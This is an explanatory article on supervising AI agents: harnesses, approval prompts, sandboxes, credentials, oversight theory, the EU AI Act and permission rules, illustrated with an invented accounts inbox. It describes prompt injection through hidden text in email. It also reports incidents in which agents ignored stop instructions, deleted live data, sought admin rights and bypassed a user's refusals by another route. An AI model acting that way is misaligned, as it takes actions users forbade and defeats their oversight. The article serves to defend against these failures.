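# Keeping people in control of AI agents

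## AI agents and the ways a person can supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions through software tools. An action is any step that reads or changes something outside the agent, such as running a command, moving a file, sending an email or paying a bill. The supervisor is the person responsible for directing the agent and for stopping or correcting it. The supervisor is often the user, though in a company they may be different people. A supervisor has effective control when they can understand what the agent is doing, can change it in time, and are willing to do so.

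Nearly all current agents are built on a large language model, the same kind of system that answers questions in a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The software around the model turns it into an agent.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. For the text to have any effect, other software, which engineers call the harness, has to read it and carry out the instruction it contains. Zhu and Cai (2026) summarize this arrangement in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes."

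Suppose someone asks an agent whether the firm has paid a supplier's March invoice. The harness sends the model the question, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, such as searching the bank records for a certain amount. The harness checks the proposal against its rules and, if they permit it, runs the search. It then adds the result, say a list of three payments, to the model's input, and the model uses it to propose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

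Most controls apply after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it. Nothing changes until the harness acts on the model's text, so the harness can refuse an action or hold it and ask a person. An approval prompt is a request that halts the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers, describes the typical case, in which the agent stops midway through a task to request permission to run a command or modify the code, and the developer approves or rejects it.

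The harness also limits what an agent's actions can affect, for example by running them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype from Microsoft that runs its web browser and code in sandboxes, which restricts the browsing agent's access to the user's own files and logged-in sessions. The user can also give it a list of permitted websites, and the agent then needs explicit approval to visit any other.

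In the return leg of the cycle, whatever the agent reads enters the model's input as text, just as the user's instructions do. An attacker can therefore hide commands to the agent in an email or web page, perhaps in white type on a white background, to make it act against its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no password, only a way to get text to the agent, which is easy if the agent handles incoming email.

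How easy a proposed action is to check depends on its form. Some agents act through structured calls that name an operation and its details, such as "pay invoice 1182, amount 640". Software can test such a call against a rule, and a person can read it. Other agents work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard, which lets them use almost any program. Zhu and Cai point out that the meaning of a click depends on window layout, timing and hidden state. A supervisor who can't see the screen learns very little from a proposal to click at a certain spot.

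### Why this differs from supervising a chatbot

A chatbot's user can check its answer before anything happens. If a draft email is rude, the user doesn't send it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) also uses email to explain agents to a general audience: a chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Because an agent can act before the user has read its work, someone has to build in a step for the user to check it.

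Mozannar and colleagues write that agents differ from earlier AI models because their tasks can run for hours and their actions can have irreversible side effects. It can be hard to tell whether an action is irreversible. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling a page never is, and clicking a button may be, depending on the button. The system sends always-irreversible actions to the user, runs never-irreversible ones automatically, and has a second model judge the uncertain ones.

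An agent's actions also affect people who never agreed to be involved. Zhu and Cai observe that sending a message or cancelling a booking changes somebody else's situation, and they warn that success in tests is therefore weak evidence about live accounts. Researchers usually test agents on copies of websites that they can reset after each run, whereas on a live account a mistake affects other people and nobody can restore the earlier state.

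Checking the finished product may miss harm that an agent does along the way. A coding agent can delete data or read a file of passwords while writing a program that works, and Wu and colleagues stress that such effects may leave no trace in the resulting code. Pace also makes supervision harder, because an agent can propose its next step seconds after the last result comes back, and a user can run several agents side by side. Mozannar and colleagues regard this multitasking as one of the main benefits of agents, even mediocre ones, but concede that people's ability to oversee them all limits it.

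### Who uses agents now

Programmers adopted agents early and use them heavily. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found in late April that 59% of about 1,100 respondents used agents at work at all, up from 31% a year earlier. The two surveys differ in sample and wording as well as date, so the gap between them does not measure growth over the spring. In the Stack Overflow survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

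Consumer agents are newer and work through people's own accounts. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent, Muse, within about six weeks of its launch on September 8, 2026. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, so many of these users are letting the agent make decisions about their money.

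OpenAI's counterpart is called Dots. These agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; they previously required a $100 plan. Dots also start work unprompted. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

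ChatGPT Wallet shows ordinary consumers an approval prompt before an agent buys something for them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says the agent doesn't receive the actual card details. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Steele adds that the company's goal is to give agents more control eventually.

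### The points at which a person can act

A person can supervise an agent by setting its goal, editing its plan, approving its actions, watching it work, interrupting it and checking the result. Mozannar and colleagues illustrate most of these with an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the request, then corrects the agent's plan so that it uses the right booking link and pick-up spot. While watching the agent's steps on screen, the employee sees that it is about to choose the wrong seat, interrupts it, and picks another seat directly in the agent's browser. The agent stops again for payment details and for approval of the booking. Afterwards, the employee reviews its actions to confirm that it booked the right shuttle.

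These points differ in how much of a person's time they take and what they can prevent. Correcting the plan takes a minute and can save an hour of misdirected work, but a person reviewing the plan can't foresee a sold-out shuttle or a malicious web page. An approval prompt interrupts the person, but it lets them stop a single bad action just before the agent takes it. Checking the result comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

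Engineers and policymakers often describe the person supervising an agent as "in the loop" or "on the loop." A person is in the loop when the agent cannot proceed past some point without that person's decision. A person is on the loop when the agent goes ahead unless the person watching it steps in. Many products combine the two, letting the agent read and draft freely but stopping it for approval before it spends money.

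Zhu and Cai treat human approval as a control channel that can itself fail, because prompts may come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. They also warn that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control.

### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use belong to the same tradition. For agents, the framework adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user.

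| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; carries out its own suggestions only after approval | Plans and directs the whole task |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
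| Approver | Works alone except at blockers and consequential actions | Names in advance what needs approval; supplies passwords; allows or refuses |
| Observer | Plans and acts entirely alone | Reads the activity log; can use an emergency off-switch |

The distinction between consultant and approver is the easiest to miss. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a research report. A consultant gets an open question about what the report should look like, while an approver gets a yes-or-no question about the agent's plan to write a casual document in bullet points. An observer also has less control than "on the loop" usually implies, because they can only shut the agent off, not redirect it.

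Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose the user's role separately from the agent's capability. For example, a developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a crude one do simple sums all day unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy, meaning how far a developer designs the agent to work without its user, from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A developer worried about an agent can therefore take away tools, require more consultation, or both.

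Zhu and Cai are sceptical of ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They would ask separately what the agent has authority to change, how long its task and its permissions last, and how directly its actions affect live systems. The objection has force because the five roles describe what the person does, not what is at stake. Someone observing an agent in a sealed test environment has less to fear than someone approving the actions of an agent with access to a bank account. Feng and colleagues partly agree. They accept that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, and they note that an agent that needs only a simple click of approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

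A smaller, practical problem is that the three people who tried out Wu and colleagues' questionnaire found the five roles slow and hard to interpret. The researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The roles are probably more useful for designing an agent than for describing a working day.

### An invented example: the accounts inbox

In a hypothetical small firm, an agent is in charge of the accounts inbox. A bookkeeper supervises the agent, which takes 200 actions a day. All figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

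| Kind of action | Number a day | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easily undone | 150 | Reading an email, drafting a reply, filing an invoice |
| Partly reversible | 40 | Sending a message, changing a supplier's record |
| Irreversible | 10 | Making a payment, permanently deleting a file |

The firm would refuse two of the 200 actions if it looked closely, but nobody knows in advance which two, and they need not be payments. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details at noon because of a forged email. The firm can prevent a loss by changing them back, but only until a routine payment goes to the new account at four o'clock. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an outcome nobody would permit. Even reading, the most harmless entry in the table, can expose the agent to a prompt injection.

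An agent that gets two of its 200 daily actions wrong is right 99% of the time. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the agent would finish a day without an error only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). In practice, errors are not fully independent, since one misread email can spoil several later steps.

The bookkeeper's work differs across the five roles. An operator does the accounts and asks the agent to look something up or write a draft. A collaborator might handle the payments and leave the filing to the agent. A consultant answers the agent's questions, such as which suppliers to pay first when cash is short. An observer gets an off-switch and a log with 200 entries.

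The number of prompts the bookkeeper must answer depends on which actions the firm requires approval for. The agent takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day, an average of about one every two and a half minutes. If only irreversible actions need approval, the bookkeeper answers 10 prompts a day and sees a bad action only if it is irreversible. Adding the partly reversible actions raises the number to 50. If every action needs approval, the bookkeeper answers 200 prompts, which include both bad actions and 198 that should be approved.

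## When a person is really in control

A bookkeeper who answers 200 approval prompts a day may have less control over an agent than one who answers ten. Control depends on what the bookkeeper knows, wants and can still change when each prompt appears. Researchers studied this problem before agents became common, mostly in weapons, cars and decision-making software, and two of their accounts apply well to agents.

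### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The supervisor needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system. Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts, so a button that halts a whole production line gives the supervisor causal power even if pressing it would usually be unwise.

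The supervisor also needs what the paper calls epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be complete.

Self-control means that the supervisor can choose any available course of action and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, as does someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A person can have self-control even when acting very quickly, like a factory worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague.

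Lastly, the supervisor needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to keep an AI hiring tool fair but also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the manager may leave the ranking uncorrected.

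In their view, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, a firm that gives its supervisor no power or no information can't fairly blame that supervisor afterwards. People seem to sense this. In an experiment that ended with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

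Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how effective it must be in a given setting. A usable test therefore has to be about a particular person and a particular action. Their paper proposes no measurements, but each of its conditions suggests some.

| Condition | Question about one action | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | If the supervisor refuses, does the outcome change? | Refuse some actions in a trial and see whether their effects still occur |
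| Epistemic access | Does the supervisor know what allowing or refusing it will lead to? | Ask for a prediction in plain words and compare it with what happens |
| Self-control | Can the supervisor attend to this decision now and act on it? | Compare decisions made early and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Does the supervisor want to refuse a bad action? | Look at targets, pay and what a refusal costs the person who makes it |

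A supervisor has to pass on all four. Excellent information doesn't make up for a dead button.

### Control with nobody at the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had defined it in detail. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. The most developed philosophical version comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include the machine, and arrive at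 two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Good results alone don't establish this. They cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, until researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that recognizes suppliers by the name in an email's sender field has the same defect. It can pay the right people every day and still pay someone who forges a supplier's name.

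The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's problem, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, nobody is in control, because no single person has both kinds of understanding. The same could easily happen with the accounts inbox, if the agent's developers know that forged emails can fool it while the bookkeeper, who answers for the payments, believes they can't.

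Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of the outcome. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink, and control can likewise rest on earlier decisions about how to build a system and where to use it. If a self-driving car is unsafe around cyclists, a city could keep it under control by giving the car a separate lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, in principle, even a weapon could stay under control without an operator approving each attack, but they doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough for this to be true in practice.

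### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts draw on Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Sterz and colleagues take their idea of self-control. In both, being present is not enough to be in control, and knowledge is essential.

Sterz and colleagues assess a person in a situation, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under tracking, control depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons, and less on a causal link between them. Suppose the agent pays a routine bill at three in the morning, within limits that the firm's owner set and understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count that payment as under human control. Sterz and colleagues would look for someone who could still change the outcome, and might find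 nobody until the office opens.

They also disagree about bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues argue that a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of people of colour is an ineffective supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control even though the commander is a war criminal. They say that control is necessary for a system to be good but doesn't guarantee it.

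The two accounts are more useful together when applied to agents. The four conditions suit an approval prompt, where one person has one decision to make, while tracking and tracing suit the many actions the agent takes without approval, which could be 150 or more a day in the accounts inbox.

### Three broken controls in the accounts inbox

Suppose the agent makes a payment and only then asks the bookkeeper to approve it. The bookkeeper understands the prompt, is alert and is willing to refuse, but lacks causal power because refusing changes nothing. If the bank can recall payments within an hour, the bookkeeper still has some power, since Sterz and colleagues count influence over a system's effects as well as over the system itself. If it can't, the prompt does some harm, because the log will show an approval that looks like a decision.

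Now suppose the prompt arrives in time but displays forty lines of code, or a proposal to click at a certain point on a screen the bookkeeper can't see. The bookkeeper has real power, because pressing "refuse" would stop the payment, but lacks epistemic access and can only guess whether to press it. Refusing everything unreadable would block the bad payments along with nearly all the good ones, and the firm would soon have no use for the agent.

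In the last case the bookkeeper sees that something is wrong and presses stop. The agent receives the instruction as one more piece of text and carries on. By the four conditions this is the same failure as the late prompt, since a stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option. But the two cases differ on tracking. A payment that went out before its prompt may still have followed the firm's reasons if, for example, the owner had decided to pay bills under $500 first and review them later. An agent that continues after a stop is failing to respond to the clearest reason a supervisor can give it, so its next payment would be correct only by luck.

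The two problems also need different repairs. The late prompt has to come before the action, so the harness must hold the payment until the person answers. The stop button has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by having the harness refuse every action after someone presses it.

Even with all three fixed, the bookkeeper would still need self-control and good intentions. Attention fades over a long run of prompts, and skill fades over months. The firm can easily weaken the bookkeeper's intentions by judging them on paying suppliers promptly, since each refusal then counts against them. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can backfire in a similar way when people must file a report after every override. They may let a bad output pass because they expect to have trouble justifying the override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers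 may be unable to prevent conflicting interests or ill will, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A supervisor who meets all four conditions can help. Whether adding a person actually does help has to be tested, and the largest body of evidence on this looks discouraging at first.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They fixed their method in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To put the experiments' 370 comparisons on a common scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

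On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), though much better than people alone (g = 0.64). So AI generally helped people, but in a typical experiment the best result would have come from using only the stronger of the two.

Results varied a lot around the averages. When people had to choose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Who was better to begin with mattered more. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the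 AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the sample shows the pattern clearly. It used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This judgment falls under epistemic access, one of the four conditions. If they are right, supervisors may struggle to correct agents more skilled than themselves. Showing people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence, two popular remedies, made no significant difference.

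The systems in these experiments were mostly older than today's agents, and about 85% of the comparisons involved decisions with a fixed set of options. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and in none of them did a person supervise software through hours of actions.

The same team has since addressed the first limit in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had also tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people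 working alone. Because the studies differed in many ways at once, the team treats these patterns as leads for new experiments. It also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Another reason not to treat either result as a verdict on supervision is that both analyses measure average performance, while a supervisor's main job may be to prevent a few expensive mistakes. The inbox agent gets 198 of its 200 daily actions right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bookkeeper reviews all 200, catches one of the two bad actions and wrongly refuses four good ones. The pair now makes five mistakes a day, while the agent alone would have made two. If the bad action the bookkeeper caught was a $20,000 transfer to a fraudster, and each wrong refusal wasted ten minutes, the firm is far better off with the bookkeeper, even though the pair is less accurate than the agent alone.

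### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that Sterz and colleagues analyse, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, the supervisor must be able to:

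- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that falls under EU product-safety law. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply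 by August 2030 in any case. An agent that pays a small firm's suppliers doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories, so the bookkeeper may never benefit from Article 14.

If the article did apply, it would cover all three broken controls, at least on paper. The power to reverse an output would address the late prompt, the duty to make output interpretable would address the unreadable one, and the last item on the list describes a working stop button. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in the article, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also notice that the list covers the system's output but never mentions its input, a gap that matters more for agents than they could have known in 2024. For example, a bookkeeper who sees only a proposed change of bank details is seeing the output. The fraud would show in the input, which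 is the forged email that prompted the change.

The article is also vague about how much oversight is enough. It requires measures "as appropriate and proportionate" and leaves the details to technical standards. Sterz and colleagues warned that those standards might not hold up in court. By 2026 the standards were late, which the amendment lists as one reason for the delay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that governance frameworks list what supervisors must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

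### The British proposal

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In the transcript, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asks about companies that use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. Burnham answers by quoting a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute reports evidence that this practice is speeding up AI development.

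The principle that people should stay in control of AI doesn't settle the hard questions of which people must have control and what would show that they have it. For example, a laboratory's engineers might be able to halt a training run at any time but no longer be able to follow the changes that AI systems are making to the next model. A government could describe these engineers as in control or not, whichever it preferred.

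Britain plans to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Human intervention corresponds to causal power. Incident reports and independent checks could give regulators some of the knowledge they need, and might help with tracing if they establish who understood a system before it went wrong. They would be less helpful to the person overseeing the system, who has to know what is happening before an incident occurs.

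### Can oversight rules excuse flawed systems?

Ben Green, a critic of rules requiring human oversight who examined 41 policy documents from around the world, doubts that they protect anyone. As Sterz and colleagues summarize his argument, evidence suggests that people are often poor at supervising AI, so requiring human oversight may mainly legitimize imperfect systems. For example, a vendor whose agent mishandles one in a hundred actions in the accounts inbox can sell it as safe because a person approves every payment. If that person misses the bad ones, the firm loses its money and the vendor can point to the approval log. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge the irony that firms often buy AI because people make mistakes, and then appoint those same people to catch the AI's mistakes.

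They reply that critics shouldn't dismiss oversight before anyone has made clear what effective oversight is. They point to studies in which operators caught automated errors, and to designs that use people more selectively. In one such design, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

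This is a good answer to anyone who would abolish human oversight, but Green only wants institutions to show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them as a safeguard. The four conditions spell out what an institution would have to show. The bird and hotel-review experiments suggest that it should have to show this separately for each task, because the same interface and an equally accurate AI produced a useful human check in one experiment and a harmful check in the other.

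## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

Because human checks don't always help, a firm has to choose what its supervisor should check. It can settle most cases before the agent starts work by writing standing rules, each of which allows a whole class of actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask each time. To set up these rules, the firm lists the actions, sorts them by what could go wrong, gives each class a rule, enforces the rules in software, and loosens them as evidence accumulates.

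Controls on what an agent may do without asking are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 accepted written policies. Choosing good rules and making sure the software applies them is harder than providing these controls.

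### Listing and sorting the actions

The list has to cover everything the agent's tools make possible, which is usually more than the firm has in mind. An email tool that can search, send, forward and delete lets the agent do all four, even if the firm only wants it to file invoices. An agent that can run its own code, or control a mouse and keyboard, can do more things than anyone could list, so the firm has to limit what the agent can access instead.

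For each action on the list, the firm needs to know whether someone can undo it, how much harm it could do and who would suffer. Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on the firm. Deleting an invoice matters little if the firm makes a backup every night and somebody knows how to restore the invoice from it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines reversibility and size of harm in one scale from 0 to 10, which the company used to grade sessions with its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score doesn't show who bears the harm. A rude email to a customer would score low, yet it affects someone who never agreed to deal with an agent. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against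 AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore records separately whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

Permission to read needs separate thought too. Opening an email changes nothing, but if the mailbox also holds payroll records, nobody can take back what the agent has read, and the agent may include the details in a later message. The firm would do better to keep payroll records out of that mailbox than to write a rule about them.

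### Allow, ask or never

"Allow" suits actions that are easy to undo, do little harm and stay inside the firm. "Never" suits harmful actions that the agent has no real need to take. "Ask" suits cases where the right answer depends on facts the firm can't know in advance. It should cover as few actions as possible, because each request takes up the bookkeeper's time.

The table applies this to the 200 daily actions in the accounts inbox. As before, all the figures are invented.

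| Class of action | Number a day | At the start | After a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email, drafting replies, filing invoices | 150 | Allow | Allow |
| Messages to existing contacts | 28 | Ask | Allow |
| Messages to new addresses | 4 | Ask | Ask |
| Changes to a supplier's postal address | 6 | Ask | Allow |
| Changes to a supplier's bank details or phone number | 2 | Ask | Ask |
| Payments up to $500, to bank details at least 30 days old | 6 | Ask | Allow |
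| All other payments | 2 | Ask | Ask |
| Permanent deletion | 2 | Never | Never |

The bookkeeper goes from 48 prompts a day, one every ten minutes, to eight, or one an hour. Forbidding deletion barely limits the agent, because it can move files to an archive instead.

Some of these rules only make sense together. In the earlier case of the forged email, the change to the supplier's bank details now triggers a prompt. If the bookkeeper approves it by mistake, the next payment to that supplier triggers another, because the bank details are less than 30 days old. A supplier's phone number belongs with its bank details rather than its postal address, because the bookkeeper would ring that number to confirm a change, and a patient fraudster would replace it first.

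### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

An instruction to the agent is only more text in the model's input. The model usually follows it, but this is not guaranteed, and a prompt injection may be enough to override it. If the limit is in the harness instead, the harness compares the amount with 500 before it carries out a payment, and no wording in the email can change the result.

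Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule letting an agent read only the files in one project folder. Software can check every attempt against that rule instantly and without ambiguity. If a model instead has to judge whether the computer's password file is relevant to fixing a web application, the question is open-ended and an attacker can influence the answer. Many products nevertheless store their "policies" in a text file that the agent reads and interprets for itself. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

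Instructions are still useful for things that no simple rule can express, such as how to treat an upset supplier. They may also reduce how often the agent attempts something forbidden. But a firm shouldn't depend on instructions to prevent unacceptable losses.

Software limits can fail too, because they depend on the harness correctly identifying each kind of action. Yan built a program in which a language model uses each tool's name and description to label its consequences, such as spending or deleting. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the program, the main label matched human judgement for 90% and the full set of labels for 69%. In a simulation of "never" rules on all 120 tools in the evaluation set, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by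 itself. A small firm whose agent has a few dozen tools can label them by hand.

A setting can also enforce less than its name suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. With Claude's permissions set to "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes acted without asking, for instance to create an email draft, and users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way inside the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, through which it opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so a firm should run its own test by setting an action to "never" and then telling the agent to do it.

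### Sandboxes, credentials and spending caps

Rules about actions fail when the agent does something nobody thought of. Limits on what the agent can reach still hold, because they don't depend on recognizing the action.

A sandbox limits which files a program can access and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system blocks attempts to open files outside the permitted folders, and connections to addresses that aren't on the permitted list fail. Each limit depends on the other, because an agent with free access to the network can upload any file it can read, and an agent with free access to the system's files may be able to switch off the network limit.

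Wang and colleagues compare the defaults of two coding agents. Aider has no sandbox, which is convenient but makes accidents more likely. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, which is safer but less convenient. A sandbox also has to keep the agent away from live systems. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

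A credential is the key, password or token that an outside service uses to identify a caller and determine what they may do. A restricted credential allows fewer actions than a person's own login. The accounts agent might get an email token that permits reading and drafting, and a login to the accounting system that can prepare a large payment but not release it. The service then blocks anything more, even if the harness has a bug. Separate credentials also let the firm identify the agent's actions in its records and cancel the agent's access without locking out the bookkeeper.

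The agent shouldn't be able to give itself more power. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A second model that checks proposed actions stopped it. A credential that couldn't assign administrative roles would also have stopped it, without relying on a model's judgement.

Restricted credentials also help when an agent responds to a refusal by trying another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews, describes a programmer who refused several of Codex's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. After a refusal, an agent can still try other ways to get the same result, but it can't use any that require a credential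 it doesn't have.

Spending caps limit the damage if an agent misuses its access to money. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent that can make purchases from a bank account can also drain it. The firm can give the agent a separate account or card with its own limit, so that the bank declines anything above it. A limit on each payment is not enough, since 40 payments of $499 come to $19,960. With a daily limit of $2,000 as well, a fraudster who gained complete control of the agent could take at most that much each day until someone noticed. Larger payments would come from the firm's main account, which only the bookkeeper can use.

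### An experiment with standing rules

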